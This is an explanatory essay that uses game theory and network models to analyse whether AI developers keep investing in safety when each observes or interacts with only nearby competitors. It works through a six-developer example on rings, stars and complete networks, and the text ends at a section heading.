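# Sustaining shared safety investment among AI developers who observe only nearby competitors

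## Shared safety investment and what counts as a nearby competitor

Companies that develop advanced AI systems make safety investments when they spend some of their money, staff time and computing power on making those systems less likely to cause harm, or hold a system back while they test it. Each company bears the burden of its own safety investment, but its rivals also benefit, because they learn from published methods and because a disaster at one company could hurt the others. Economists call something that also benefits those who did not contribute to it a public good, and they call benefiting without contributing free riding.

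Whether a group can keep contributing to a public good is an old question. For AI developers, the answer depends on what "nearby competitor" means. A developer competes hard with some developers and hardly at all with the rest, can observe the safety work of a few, and may copy the habits of one or two. The term could refer to any of these groups.

### Six developers

Six developers, A to F, each decide whether to invest in safety. Investing costs a developer 1 and yields a total benefit of 3, which all six share equally, so each developer gets 0.5 from every investment, including its own. If all six invest, each receives 3, pays 1 and ends with 2. If none invest, each ends with 0. A developer that doesn't invest while the other five do pays nothing and ends with 2.5.

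| Number of others who invest | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff if the developer invests | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Payoff if it does not | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

Each payoff in the lower row is 0.5 higher than the one above it, because an investor puts in 1 and gets back only 0.5. Each time a developer stays out, the other five together lose 2.5, so the group as a whole loses 2.

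This is a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* identifies by three features: each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do; everyone prefers universal cooperation to none; and the best position is to be the only one who does not cooperate (the worst is to be the only one who does). Here a developer does better by free riding than it would under universal investment only if it is the sole free rider. With one other free rider it gets 2, the same as under universal investment, and with two others it gets 1.5.

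The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that in some free-rider problems, where contributors are few and the good matters enough, paying for it alone can be worthwhile. In the six-developer case, that would happen once the total benefit of an investment passed 6, because the investor's own sixth would then exceed its cost. This is not far-fetched when there are only a handful of firms and the possible harm is very large. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar possibility for states, some of which might gain enough from AI safety to provide it whatever others did. The example here assumes a total benefit of 3, so investing is worthwhile for the group but not for any developer alone.

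*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes an effect similar to the division by six in a more detailed model. Several AI laboratories (three in the main case) race to build systems better than human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all of them stand to gain, but each laboratory counts only its own share of the added danger when it decides how fast to go.

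Both the example and Gan's model leave out everyone who does not develop AI, which is a large omission. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, and companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. So even if all six developers invest, which solves the problem among themselves, they may still spend less on safety than the public would want.

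### What the money buys, and who gets it

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes how a company in a race can gain speed by cutting its investment in "safety, security, and impact evaluation", which gives its rivals a reason to cut theirs. Much of this investment goes to staff who test systems for dangerous behaviour before release or protect them from theft and intrusion, and to computing power for running the tests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes contributing resources to a common effort, as with volunteering for military service, from constraining one's own conduct, as with limiting pollution. Testing is a contribution of resources, while holding back a finished system is a constraint that causes the developer to lose sales and competitive position.

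In Gan's model, a laboratory divides its computing power among customers, research that makes systems more capable, and safety research, which gets 5 percent. When laboratories compete at full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Raising the safety share to 25 percent at every laboratory lowers that to 53.6 percent, while a common slower pace lowers it to 4.1 percent. These figures rest on assumptions borrowed from a scenario, and Gan does not offer them as estimates of real risk. But they are a reason not to equate safety investment with the size of the safety team, because most of the protection in the model comes from going slower. A laboratory that slows down when its rivals do not loses its chance at the commercial prize. The six-developer example uses the number 1 to represent everything a developer gives up for safety.

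A good is usually considered public if one party's use leaves no less for others and nobody can keep others from using it. Blomquist and colleagues find that the inputs to safety investment meet neither condition. An engineer who works for one developer does not work for another, and each developer's computing power and research budget are its own. The knowledge this work produces comes much closer to being a public good, because any number of developers can apply a method for finding out what goes on inside a model, or run the same test, without using it up.

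A developer's safety investment can benefit rivals by giving them knowledge and by lowering the risk they share. The developer can withhold only the knowledge, at least for a time, and it has a motive to do so when the same technique also makes systems more capable. Blomquist and colleagues treat this overlap as one of the main obstacles to sharing. If A invents a test and never publishes it, B can't use it in its own testing, but B may still benefit because the test makes an accident at A less likely.

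Safety investments also differ in which developers they benefit. A global good benefits every developer equally, as the investments in the six-developer example do. A local good benefits only the investor's neighbours, and perhaps the investor. For example, if A and B sell to the same hospitals, a scandal at A may drive away B's customers but not C's, so A's precautions against that scandal are a local good. Precautions against a catastrophe like the one in Gan's model are a global good.

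### Rings, stars and complete networks

A network is a set of actors and the links between them. Two linked actors are neighbours, and an actor's degree, *k*, is its number of neighbours. Three network shapes are enough for most purposes.

In a ring, the six developers form a circle. A is linked to B and F, B to A and C, and so on, so every developer has degree 2. In a star, one developer, say A, is linked to each of the other five, which have no links among themselves, so A has degree 5 and the rest have degree 1. An actor with far more links than most others, like A here, is called a hub. The average degree in this star is about 1.7, which describes neither the hub nor the other developers. In a complete network, every developer is linked to every other, so all six have degree 5. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, treat the complete network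 as the reference case and call it a well-mixed population, meaning that any two individuals are equally likely to interact.

The distance between developers also matters, mainly for how news spreads. On the ring, D is three steps from A, through either C and B or E and F. In the star, no two developers are more than two steps apart, but every route between two outer developers runs through the hub. In the complete network, every developer is one step from every other.

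Links can also run one way. Nava (2015), in *Repeated Games and Networks*, starts from mutual links, where A is B's neighbour exactly when B is A's, and notes that other researchers drop this requirement. One-way links are the natural case for observation. If B publishes its test results and A publishes nothing, A can see B but B cannot see A.

### Near in what sense?

Three different networks can connect the same six developers, depending on what counts as a link, and the literature on each has developed partly independently.

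In the payoff network, a link means that one actor gains or loses directly from another's conduct. Bramoullé and Kranton (2016) study games on fixed networks of this kind, where an actor's result depends on what its neighbours do. Their cases include local public goods.

The monitoring network shows who can observe whose safety investment. In *Cooperation with Network Monitoring* (Wolitzky, 2012), a player observes another's action either perfectly or not at all. Real observation is less clear-cut, and whether AI firms observe each other well enough is an empirical question.

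The imitation network records who copies whose conduct. Biologists introduced it as the network of reproduction, which shows whose offspring can replace whom, but the same mathematics describes people or firms that adopt a successful neighbour's practice. In *Evolutionary graph theory*, Ohtsuki, Pacheco and Nowak (2007) give this network a separate graph from the one that determines who plays with whom. *Cooperation enhanced by the difference between interaction and learning neighborhoods* (2007) notes that most earlier work had treated the two as identical.

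The developers that affect a developer's payoff can differ from those it copies, even when a modeller uses a single network. Suppose the six developers stand on a ring and each runs a joint safety project with its two neighbours. A takes part in its own project, in B's and in F's. B's project includes C, and F's includes E, so A's payoff depends on four other developers. If A copies only its neighbours, it copies two. *Bipartite Graphs as Models of Population Structures in Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* finds this mismatch in the usual way of putting group games on networks, where players generally copy fewer players than they interact with.

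The reach of the benefit must be considered alongside these three networks. Strictly, it belongs to the payoff network, since a global good links every developer to every other. It deserves separate treatment because developers affect one another's payoffs in more than one way. A may compete for customers only with B and F, and a map of the market would then show a ring. But A could also suffer from a failure at C, D or E, with which it has no commercial contact.

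A formula from Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, makes the reach explicit. The payoff of player *i* is

*u*ᵢ = Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*a*ⱼ) − *a*ᵢ

where *a*ᵢ is what *i* spends on cooperation, *f*ᵢⱼ(*a*ⱼ) is the benefit that *i* receives from *j*'s spending, and the sum runs over all the other players. In the six-developer case the benefit is 0.5 for every pair, and the cost term is also 0.5, the price of 1 less the investor's own share. To turn the global good into a local one on the ring, keep the 0.5 between neighbours and put 0 everywhere else. An investment by A then benefits A, B and F. Its total yield falls from 3 to 1.5, and universal investment leaves each developer with 0.5 instead of 2.

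Another approach keeps the total benefit at 3 and splits it among the three developers within reach. Each gets 1, so the investor breaks even on its own share and is no longer tempted to free ride. Both are reasonable readings of "local", but they describe quite different situations. A comparison between local and global goods therefore means little unless we know whether the benefit per developer or the total benefit stays the same.

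In a harder case, A can observe only B and F, but a failure at any of the other five developers would harm it. The monitoring network is a ring and the payoff network is complete. All six are investing, and then D stops. A's payoff falls from 2 to 1.5, but A sees that B and F are still investing. Only C and E can see that D has stopped.

If A could observe its own payoff precisely, it could work out that one of C, D and E had stopped, though not which. AI developers probably cannot do this, because much of the benefit of safety work is a lower chance of disaster, which does not appear in anyone's accounts. Wolitzky's model assumes that players do not observe their own payoffs. One justification he gives is that all payoffs may arrive together when the game ends, at a date nobody knows in advance, which fits a catastrophe rather well.

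Developer A can observe only B and F, but all five rivals can harm it. A theorem about players who are affected only by their neighbours therefore does not cover A, even though A's monitoring network looks just like the one in the theorem. Nava lists A's situation, global interaction with local monitoring, among the departures from his standard setup. A could also read safety reports from all five rivals but lose customers to only two of them. Which combination is closest to the real industry depends on how firms share staff, chip suppliers and published work.

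### What it means for investment to last

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures and that evidence on how well these work in the long term is limited. When theorists study whether such shared adoption can last, they use "last" in three separate senses, and adoption that lasts in one sense may not last in another.

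Investment is an equilibrium of a single decision if everyone chooses once and no developer could do better by changing only its own choice. The table shows that universal investment fails this test in the six-developer example, because a developer that stops investing gains 0.5. Whether it also fails when benefits are local is a question about network games played once.

Shared safety investment can be an equilibrium when the same developers meet period after period and can base today's conduct on what they have seen. Under grim trigger, for example, a developer invests until it sees anyone fall short, then never invests again. How strongly this threat deters a developer depends on the discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that it gives to the next period relative to the present one. Wolitzky mentions that δ can also be read as the probability that the game continues. This reading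 may be more useful for firms that could fail or be overtaken.

Cutting safety investment is an awkward way to punish one rival. Nava separates games in which a player can treat each neighbour differently from games in which one action applies to everybody. Warning rivals about a flaw fits the first kind, because A can refuse to warn just one of them. Testing fits the second, because A's tests of its own system benefit both B and F. If B cuts its testing and A responds by cutting its own, A also hurts F, and if safety is a global good, it hurts C, D and E too.

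Finally, investment can be a practice that spreads or survives through imitation, without anyone having to work out a best reply. In the process that Nowak and colleagues use for networks, one individual at a time reconsiders its strategy and copies a neighbour's, and more successful neighbours are more likely to be copied. An assumption about how actors revise their strategies is called an update rule. One can then ask whether investing becomes more common than not investing over a long period, or whether a population of investors can resist a small number of free riders (evolutionary stability). The answers are probabilities, because a practice with an advantage can still die out by chance in a finite population, and a population of six is very small. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses a model of this kind, the AI race game, in which development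 teams choose between a SAFE strategy that costs something and an UNSAFE one that is free and faster.

Imitation and repeated dealings overlap, because strategies that spread by copying can also depend on past conduct. Wolitzky distinguishes the two literatures by method. Evolutionary studies tend to compare a few strategies fixed in advance, such as always cooperating and always defecting, and track which one spreads, while equilibrium analysis lets players choose any strategy. A practice can therefore survive in an evolutionary model because the model doesn't include the strategy that would profitably deviate from it, and equilibrium analysis can identify an equilibrium that real firms would never reach.

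### Shelter or hiding place

Two intuitions about local interaction pull in opposite directions.

Local benefits let cooperators shelter one another. When benefits go mainly to neighbours, cooperators surrounded mostly by other cooperators receive most of what cooperators give. Nowak and colleagues describe this mechanism as clustering, and it is usually called network reciprocity. Suppose the local good provides 0.5 per developer on the ring, and A, B and C invest while D, E and F do not. B, in the middle of the investors, gets 0.5 after its costs, while E, in the middle of the free riders, gets 0. At the edge between the groups, however, D free rides beside C and gets 0.5, while C gets 0. Whether investment lasts therefore depends on who copies whom at the edges, and by what rule.

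The other intuition is that local interaction hides defection. Wolitzky (2013), in *Communication with Tokens in Repeated Games on Networks*, says a key obstacle to cooperation in many networks is that people outside a relationship cannot observe behaviour within it. *Cooperative networks with robust private monitoring* compares networks where all of a player's neighbours can see it cheat one of them, and so can all punish it at once, with networks where it can cheat some neighbours without the others finding out. In the six-developer case, all five rivals would see a cut by D in a complete monitoring network, but only C and E see it on a ring. The other three keep investing, and D keeps collecting its 0.5 from each of them, until they learn of the cut.

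The two intuitions are compatible because they concern different networks. Shelter depends on who receives the benefits and who copies whom, while hiding depends on who can see whom. An industry could easily allow hiding without providing shelter. A is in that position, with two visible rivals but five possible sources of harm.

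## Who pays for safety when firms invest once

In the six-developer example, nobody invests because investing never pays off for the developer that does it, however much the others have already invested. That assumption is harsh, since a developer whose systems nobody had tested would probably pay for some testing by itself, and would value the hundredth test much less than the first. Bramoullé and Kranton (2007), in *Public goods in networks*, study who invests when some investment is worth making alone and an actor's investment benefits only itself and its neighbours. In that case, somebody always invests.

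### The point at which a developer stops

All the developers choose at the same time, and only once. Developer *i* invests an amount *e*ᵢ and receives

*U*ᵢ = *b*(*e*ᵢ + Σ *e*ⱼ) − *c* *e*ᵢ

where the sum runs over *i*'s neighbours and *c* is the cost of a unit of investment. The function *b* gives the benefit from all the investment within *i*'s reach. It keeps rising as that total grows, but more and more slowly. A unit from a neighbour is worth exactly as much as a unit of one's own.

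Bramoullé and Kranton write e∗ for the total investment at which one more unit brings a benefit of exactly *c*. A developer gains by investing more until the total reaches e∗, after which another unit costs more than it returns. So each developer invests e∗ minus what its neighbours invest, or nothing if they already provide e∗ or more.

For example, if *c* is 1 and *b*(*x*) is 2√*x*, then e∗ is 1. A developer with no investing neighbour spends 1 and gets a benefit of 2, for a net payoff of 1. A developer with one investing neighbour gets the same benefit without spending anything, so its net payoff is 2.

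### Investors and free riders on the ring

In a specialised equilibrium, every developer invests either the full e∗ or nothing. Two linked developers can't both invest, because each would already have e∗ from the other and would stop. Every free rider must be linked to at least one investor, or it would start investing itself. Graph theorists call a set of investors that meets both conditions a maximal independent set. Every network contains at least one such set, so a specialised equilibrium always exists when benefits run both ways along each link.

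On the ring of six, A, C and E form one of these sets and together invest 3e∗. A and D form another and together invest only 2e∗, with B and F relying on A, and C and E relying on D. There is also an equilibrium without free riders, in which each developer invests e∗/3 and gets the other two thirds of e∗ from its neighbours. With the numbers above, the outcomes compare as follows.

| Outcome | Total invested | Payoff of an investor | Payoff of a free rider | Payoff of all six together |
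|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring: A, C and E invest | 3 | 1 | 2.83 | 11.49 |
| Ring: A and D invest | 2 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Ring: equal shares | 2 | 1.67 | none | 10 |
| Complete network: one invests | 1 | 1 | 2 | 11 |

Total investment in any equilibrium on the ring is at least 2, because each of the six developers needs at least 1 unit from itself and its two neighbors combined, and each unit counts for three developers. *Refinement of the Equilibrium of Public Goods Games over Networks* (2016) shows more generally that in regular networks, where everyone has the same number of neighbors, equal shares give the lowest total cost of any equilibrium.

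All the ring outcomes fall far short of what the six developers would choose together. If they counted the benefit of each investment to all three developers it reaches, each would invest 3, enjoy 9 and end with a payoff of 3, for a joint payoff of 18. Free riding leads to too little investment in this model, whereas in the earlier table it led to none.

When A, C and E invest, B does much better than A, even though B, D and F could equally well have been the investors. In a one-shot game, the six firms have no way to settle who should pay, so they could all wait for one another, or all pay. Having several kinds of safety work might reduce the inequality. Kundu and Pandey (2021) extend the model to several goods whose benefits simply add up, and the specialists in each good again form a maximal independent set. A, C and E could pay for testing while B, D and F paid for security, so no developer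 would free ride on everything.

### Which of these outcomes would survive a slip

Bramoullé and Kranton test an equilibrium by disturbing it slightly, then letting every developer respond each round to what its neighbours did in the previous one. The equilibrium is stable if play returns to it.

If A, C and E are the investors and A's investment slips from 1 to 0.9, B still has 1 from C and F still has 1 from E. Neither reacts, and A returns to 1 in the next round. Even if A dropped to zero, B and F would not start investing.

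When A and D are the only investors, B and F depend on A alone. If A drops to 0.9, B and F each invest 0.1 to fill the gap, while A returns to 1. A then sees 0.2 coming from its neighbours and cuts to 0.8, while B and F see A back at 1 and drop to 0. In the next round, they see A at 0.8 and invest 0.2 each. A's shortfall doubles every second round, from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, and investment never returns to the original pattern. Equal shares break down in a similar way. If all six firms invest 0.30 instead of 0.33, each responds with 0.40, then 0.20, then 0.60.

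Each free rider has two investing neighbours in the stable case but only one in the unstable case. Bervoets and Faure restate the 2007 result for isolated equilibria only, meaning those with no other equilibria right beside them. In their version, an isolated equilibrium is stable if and only if it is specialised and every free rider has at least two investing neighbours. The outcome in which A and D invest is not isolated, because they can shift any fraction of their investment to B and E and every developer will still have a total investment of exactly 1 within reach.

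Bramoullé and Kranton often found no stable equilibrium, and Bervoets and Faure attribute this to the focus on isolated equilibria. They show that every network has at least one stable connected set of equilibria, and that a connected set is stable if it contains one of the largest possible independent sets. In a complete network of six developers, every way of dividing e∗ among them is an equilibrium, and these equilibria form one connected set, so total investment is stable even though no particular division of it is.

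A stronger objection is that the whole picture assumes a neighbour's unit of investment is as good as one's own. B mostly tests its own systems, and much of that work may be of little use to A. In *Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks*, Misiak and Dziubiński (2026) analyse games where a neighbour's unit counts for only a fraction of one's own. They draw on an earlier theorem that the equilibrium is unique when that fraction is below a threshold set by the shape of the network. The threshold is one half for the ring of six and 1 for a complete network. If a neighbour's unit is worth a quarter of one's own, the only equilibrium on the ring has every developer investing 0.67, a total of 4. A sharp split between developers who invest and those who free-ride therefore requires rivals' safety work to be a fairly good substitute for one's own,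 which is doubtful for testing, though less so for published methods.

Misiak and Dziubiński also find that adjustment can be slow. They let one randomly chosen actor respond at a time, and in some networks an actor stays idle until the others have almost settled, then starts to invest and disrupts their choices. Firms that must commit a budget once may do so long before the network is near an equilibrium.

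### More links, less investment

In a complete network, one full investor is enough to satisfy all six firms, so total investment is e∗. In the ring where A, C and E invest, the total is three times as large. This is less of an advantage than it sounds, because every firm has at least e∗ within reach in both networks. The extra investment only gives B, D and F a second e∗ within reach.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on the benefit function. Moving from the complete network to the ring costs the group 2 more, but the second unit is worth 0.83 to each of B, D and F, or 2.49 in all. The group's net benefit is therefore 11.49 in the ring and 11 in the complete network. The complete network would be better if the second unit were worth less than two thirds to each of them, or if only A and D invested in the ring. Bramoullé and Kranton likewise claim only that overall welfare *can* be higher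 when a network has holes in it.

Adding a single link can lower both total investment and the joint payoff. Suppose A, C and E are investing and A and C become neighbours. Each now has e∗ from the other, so one of them can stop. If C stops, A and E still cover everyone, but total investment falls from 3 to 2 and the joint payoff from 11.49 to 10.83. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn find a related effect in a model where people learn from their own experiments and their neighbours'. People experiment less when they can learn from neighbours, and denser networks produce less information in total.

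These results hold only if the good is local. If it is global, the payoff network is complete, even if the developers compete on a ring. With A, C and E each investing 1, A would benefit from a total of 3. It would lose 0.64 in benefit and save 1 if it stopped investing, so it would stop. The developers would keep cutting until the total was back to e∗, which would eliminate the ring's advantage. Equilibrium would also fall much further short of the group's best total, which is 36 for a global good in this example. It would supply a thirty-sixth of that total, compared with a sixth when the good is local and A, C and E invest.

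This comparison holds the benefit per developer fixed. If the benefit of each unit of safety is instead divided equally among the developers it reaches, the thresholds fall to a third on the ring and a sixth in the complete network. A, C and E would then invest 1 in total, and the developers in the complete network would invest only a sixth in total. Total investment is still higher when benefits are local, and by a larger ratio than before.

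A sole payer might also be unable to afford all of e∗. *Constrained public goods in networks* (Allouch and King, 2019) adds limits on what each actor can provide. If no developer can provide more than half of e∗, a complete network needs at least two payers. This would be likely if e∗ were large compared with one firm's safety budget.

### When the least careful developer sets the level

So far the firms' investments have added together, so one firm could make up for another's shortfall. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that some public goods work differently. If landowners each build a section of a sea wall, the wall protects their island only as well as its lowest section. In this weakest-link case, overall safety equals the smallest investment any firm makes, and firm *i*'s payoff becomes *b*(min *e*) − *c* *e*ᵢ.

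If all six developers invest the same amount, from 0 to e∗, none gains by changing its investment alone. Investing more would not raise the minimum, and investing less would lower it, losing the developer at least as much benefit as it saves. Every common level from 0 to e∗ is therefore an equilibrium. Each developer's payoff is 1 at e∗, 0.75 at a quarter of e∗, and 0 at zero investment.

Developers can no longer free ride, because none can enjoy more safety than it provides. The best equilibrium is also the best outcome for the group, which was never true when investments added up. The remaining problem is matching, since each developer wants to invest e∗ if it expects everyone else to, but very little if it expects someone to skimp. On a ring, these levels stay the same when a developer's safety depends only on the lowest investment among itself and its two neighbours. Each developer still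 matches the lower of its two neighbours' investments, so if D cuts its investment, C and E cut theirs, then B and F, then A.

Now suppose the weakest-link good is global but A knows only what B and F will invest. Both plan to invest 1, so A does too. But D, three steps away, invests 0.25. Everyone's safety is then 0.25, and A ends with 0, whereas matching D would have left it with 0.75. A wasted three quarters of its spending and could not have foreseen this from B's and F's plans.

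A developer that foresees this will invest less even when everyone is careful. Suppose A thinks that each of C, D and E will invest 1 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise. The chance that all three invest is 0.9 cubed, or 0.73, so A's expected payoff is 0.73 × 2√*e* − *e*, which is highest when A invests about 0.53. If the probability is 0.8 instead, A's best choice drops to 0.26. Modest doubt about each of three unseen firms can therefore cut A's investment by about half or more. If investments added up, the same doubt would lead A to invest more, because a suspected shortfall elsewhere would make A's own units more valuable.

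Hirshleifer's opposite case is the best-shot good, where one provider within reach is enough and a second adds nothing. *Statistical Mechanics of maximal independent sets* (2009) credits Hirshleifer with introducing this game for complete networks. On any network, the game's equilibria are exactly the maximal independent sets. On the ring, the investors can again be A, C and E, or just A and D. This time A and D are the better choice, since the extra coverage from a third investor is worthless.

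AI safety work seems to contain some of each. A published method for detecting dangerous behaviour is close to best-shot, because one developer can find it and all can use it. Precautions against a catastrophe at any laboratory are closer to weakest-link. In Gan's race model, one laboratory's catastrophe ruins them all, so if failures are independent, A's precautions help only when no other laboratory fails. This is milder than a strict weakest-link case, because A's care always lowers the shared risk somewhat, but it gives A the same reason to worry about firms it can't observe.

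### Benefits that run one way

So far, links have carried benefits in both directions, but benefits can also run one way, as when B publishes its methods and A does not. *Public Goods Provision in Directed Networks* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) keeps Bramoullé and Kranton's payoffs and changes only the links, which can now be one-way. The network is fixed, everyone knows it, and each developer benefits only from those it has an outgoing link to.

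The investors in a specialised equilibrium must now form what graph theorists call a kernel, meaning that no investor benefits from another and every free rider benefits from at least one. Unlike a maximal independent set, a kernel may not exist. Suppose B benefits from A, C from B, and A from C. If A invests, B stops, so C has to invest, and then A no longer wants to. In the only equilibrium, each invests e∗/2. This equilibrium is unstable, as Huang and colleagues prove for every equilibrium that isn't specialised.

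Closed loops with an odd number of members cause this problem, and without any such loop a specialised equilibrium always exists. If the network has no loops at all, there is exactly one equilibrium of this kind, and it is stable. The way to find it is to start with the developers who benefit from nobody. They have to invest, those who benefit from them free ride, and the process repeats for the remaining developers. If A learns from B, B learns from C, and C learns from nobody, then C invests, B free rides, and A has to invest because its only source is a free rider. Who invested was arbitrary on the two-way ring, but here it depends on each developer's position in the network.

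A one-way ring of six has an even number of members, so it has specialised equilibria in which either A, C and E or B, D and F invest. The outcome where only A and D invest is no longer an equilibrium, because two of the free riders would lose their source. But the three-investor outcome is no longer stable, because each free rider now has a single source and a slip by A passes from one developer to the next around the ring without dying out.

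Huang and colleagues also show that turning one-way links into two-way links never destroys a specialised equilibrium, because investors remain unlinked to each other and free riders receive at least as much as before. If B already learns from A, letting A learn from B preserves the equilibrium, but linking two investors who had no contact, like A and C earlier, can destroy it. They conclude that more reciprocity improves welfare, though this holds only when the best equilibrium is a specialised one, and it concerns which equilibria exist rather than which one firms would reach.

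Sharing may also be limited by capacity. *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks with Constraints on Sharing* (Deligkas, Gutin and colleagues, 2025) models players who can each share an indivisible good they buy with only a fixed number of the players they link to, and must choose which. This would suit a developer with enough staff to examine two rivals' systems but not five. When each buyer can share with two others, in some networks even the best equilibrium in which no player randomises has about twice as many buyers as are needed to serve everyone.

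### A supplier whose spending protects its customers

Many firms that use AI buy access to another company's model, and the seller's safety work benefits all of them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one upstream provider and at least two downstream firms that compete with one another. The provider first decides how much to invest in safety, then bargains with each firm separately over an access fee. The firms then choose their own safety investment and, finally, how much to produce. Downstream firms lose money or reputation when accidents happen, and the provider cares about safety only because a safer model earns higher fees.

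Tsoy arrives at a rule much like Bramoullé and Kranton's. Each firm has a target level of safety and tops up whatever the provider supplies, or invests nothing if the provider already meets the target. Each unit of the provider's work adds less as the total grows, because general training data fits each firm's own business imperfectly. As long as the firms are still topping up, more spending by the provider leaves total safety at the target and only shifts the cost from the firms to the provider.

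The provider may invest less than would maximise the industry's profit, because bargaining gives it only part of the gain. For example, suppose the parties have equal bargaining power, the firms pay by subscription, and the usefulness of the provider's data grows with the square root of the amount. Under Tsoy's formula, while the firms are still topping up, the provider then invests a quarter of the amount that would be best for the industry. Each firm pays separately for protection that the provider could have bought once for all of them. Together the firms would pay the provider to do more, but they negotiate one by one. Making the provider liable for part of the existing accident costs doesn't help, because the provider passes those costs on in its fees.

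The downstream firms, by contrast, generally invest more than would maximise industry profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals, which benefits the firm but is largely a transfer within the industry. Under Tsoy's formulas, with six firms whose products are halfway between unrelated and identical, a cut in one firm's accident costs is worth 2.67 times as much to that firm as to the industry. Tsoy's main welfare measure adds consumers' gains from trade to industry profit but leaves out direct harm to consumers from accidents. With six firms, investment exceeds the level that would maximise this measure only when their products are fairly close substitutes.

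Whether this solves the free-rider problem depends on who suffers from an accident. In Tsoy's model, an accident at one firm helps its competitors. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only lower-impact errors, such as toxic output or unqualified advice, whose frequency falls steadily with more training data. The firms are also identical, and access to the AI model doesn't let any of them drive the others out.

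Moreover, the six developers would mostly be upstream providers in this market, and Tsoy's model has only one. An appendix sketches a version with several providers, in which investment levels stay the same and fees fall, provided that customers find it costly to switch. But the sketch includes no safety benefit that passes from one provider to another, so it doesn't show whether A would rely on B's testing. A supplier shared by several developers could act as their provider, but only for safety work that it can do on their behalf.

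## When safe conduct spreads by copying neighbours

Evolutionary models assume less reasoning than one-shot games, in which developers work out the best reply to what their neighbours do. Each developer either invests in safety or doesn't, and earns a payoff that depends partly on what its neighbours do. From time to time, one developer looks at how well others are doing and copies one of them. Investing may then spread from one developer to the rest or die out.

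Safety investment is unlikely to spread by copying in a well-mixed population, where every developer is equally likely to interact with every other. Investors benefit everyone equally, so free riders do better by the amount they save, and others tend to copy them. When developers interact only with neighbours, investors can benefit mostly one another. Whether this is enough for investment to spread depends on the number of developers, the number of neighbours each has, and the rule for copying.

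### Clusters on a grid

Martin Nowak and Robert May published the best-known early model in 1992. *Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph* credits them with discovering that cooperation can emerge on a lattice where each player interacts only with its four or eight nearest neighbours. In this kind of model, each cell of a square grid holds a cooperator or a defector, which plays with all its neighbours and adds up its scores. In the next round, the cell takes the strategy of the highest scorer among its current player and that player's neighbours. The process is not random, as the textbook *Evolutionary Dynamics* points out, so the payoffs and the starting pattern determine the outcome.

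Suppose every cell has eight neighbours. A cooperator scores 1 for each cooperating neighbour, a defector scores 1.5 for each, and nobody scores anything from a defecting neighbour. A single defector in a large field of cooperators scores 12, while each of its eight neighbours scores 7, so all eight copy it.

The defectors now form a three-by-three block and mostly face one another. The four at the corners do best, each scoring 7.5 from five cooperating neighbours. But every cooperator bordering the block has a neighbour further out that scores the full 8, so no more cooperators switch. The corner defectors don't switch either, because the best cooperator they can see scores 7. The block stays at nine defectors forever. In a well-mixed population with the same payoffs, the defectors would have taken over.

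Clusters of cooperators can also grow. Along a straight front, a cooperator in the front row has five cooperating neighbours and scores 5. The defector opposite has three and scores 4.5, so it switches. It no longer switches once defectors earn more than 5/3 per cooperating neighbour. EvoLudo, an online tutorial on evolutionary games, gives the same figure as a rough limit for the survival of clusters under this kind of copying. According to the tutorial, clusters are also vulnerable at corners and ragged edges, and adding noise to the copying or the grid tends to shrink the range of payoffs in which they survive.

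### A rule for large populations

In 2006 Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, replaced the grid with networks of many shapes and made copying partly random. A cooperator pays a cost *c* for each of its neighbours, and each neighbour receives a benefit *b*. Defectors pay nothing and provide no benefit. The main update rule is called death-birth because, in its biological version, a random individual dies and its neighbours compete to fill the empty place. For firms, a randomly chosen developer drops its practice and adopts a neighbour's, and is more likely to copy a more successful neighbour. The developer's own past results don't affect the choice.

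Ohtsuki and colleagues found that selection favours cooperation if

*b*/*c* > *k*

so the benefit-to-cost ratio has to exceed the number of neighbours.

Suppose a row of investors ending in B and C meets a row of free riders starting with D and E on a long ring. B has two investing neighbours and earns 2*b* − 2*c*, while C has one and earns *b* − 2*c*. D earns *b* and E earns nothing.

If D reconsiders, it compares its neighbours C and E, and C earns more than E if *b* exceeds 2*c*. If C reconsiders, it compares B and D, and B earns more than D under the same condition. The free rider D always earns more than C, the investor next to it, but no developer chooses between copying those two. The condition is the general rule with *k* = 2, the value of *k* on a ring.

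On networks with more links, clusters break up into shapes too complicated to follow one by one, so Ohtsuki and colleagues used an approximation that tracks pairs of neighbours. When a cooperator and a defector compete for the same place, the cooperator has on average one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector does. That extra cooperator adds *b* to its payoff, while helping its *k* neighbours subtracts *ck*, so the cooperator has the higher payoff if *b* exceeds *ck*.

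The derivation assumes a population much larger than *k* and weak selection, meaning that the game has only a small effect on an individual's overall success. In simulations with 100 and 500 individuals, the rule was necessary but not quite sufficient. It fitted better in the larger population, and slightly less well where some individuals had far more links than others. *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* (Sheng, McAvoy and colleagues, 2026) derives the same rule from a more general method that also covers interactions in groups.

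"Favours" is defined here in terms of fixation probability. If nobody introduces new practices, copying eventually leaves everyone with the same one. A practice's fixation probability is the chance that everyone ends up with it when it starts with a single, randomly placed individual. If payoffs made no difference, this would be 1/*N* in a population of *N*. Ohtsuki and colleagues count cooperation as favoured when a lone cooperator's fixation probability is above 1/*N* and a lone defector's is below it. Others require only that the cooperator's be higher than the defector's, which is equivalent for this game under weak selection.

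### Six developers are very few

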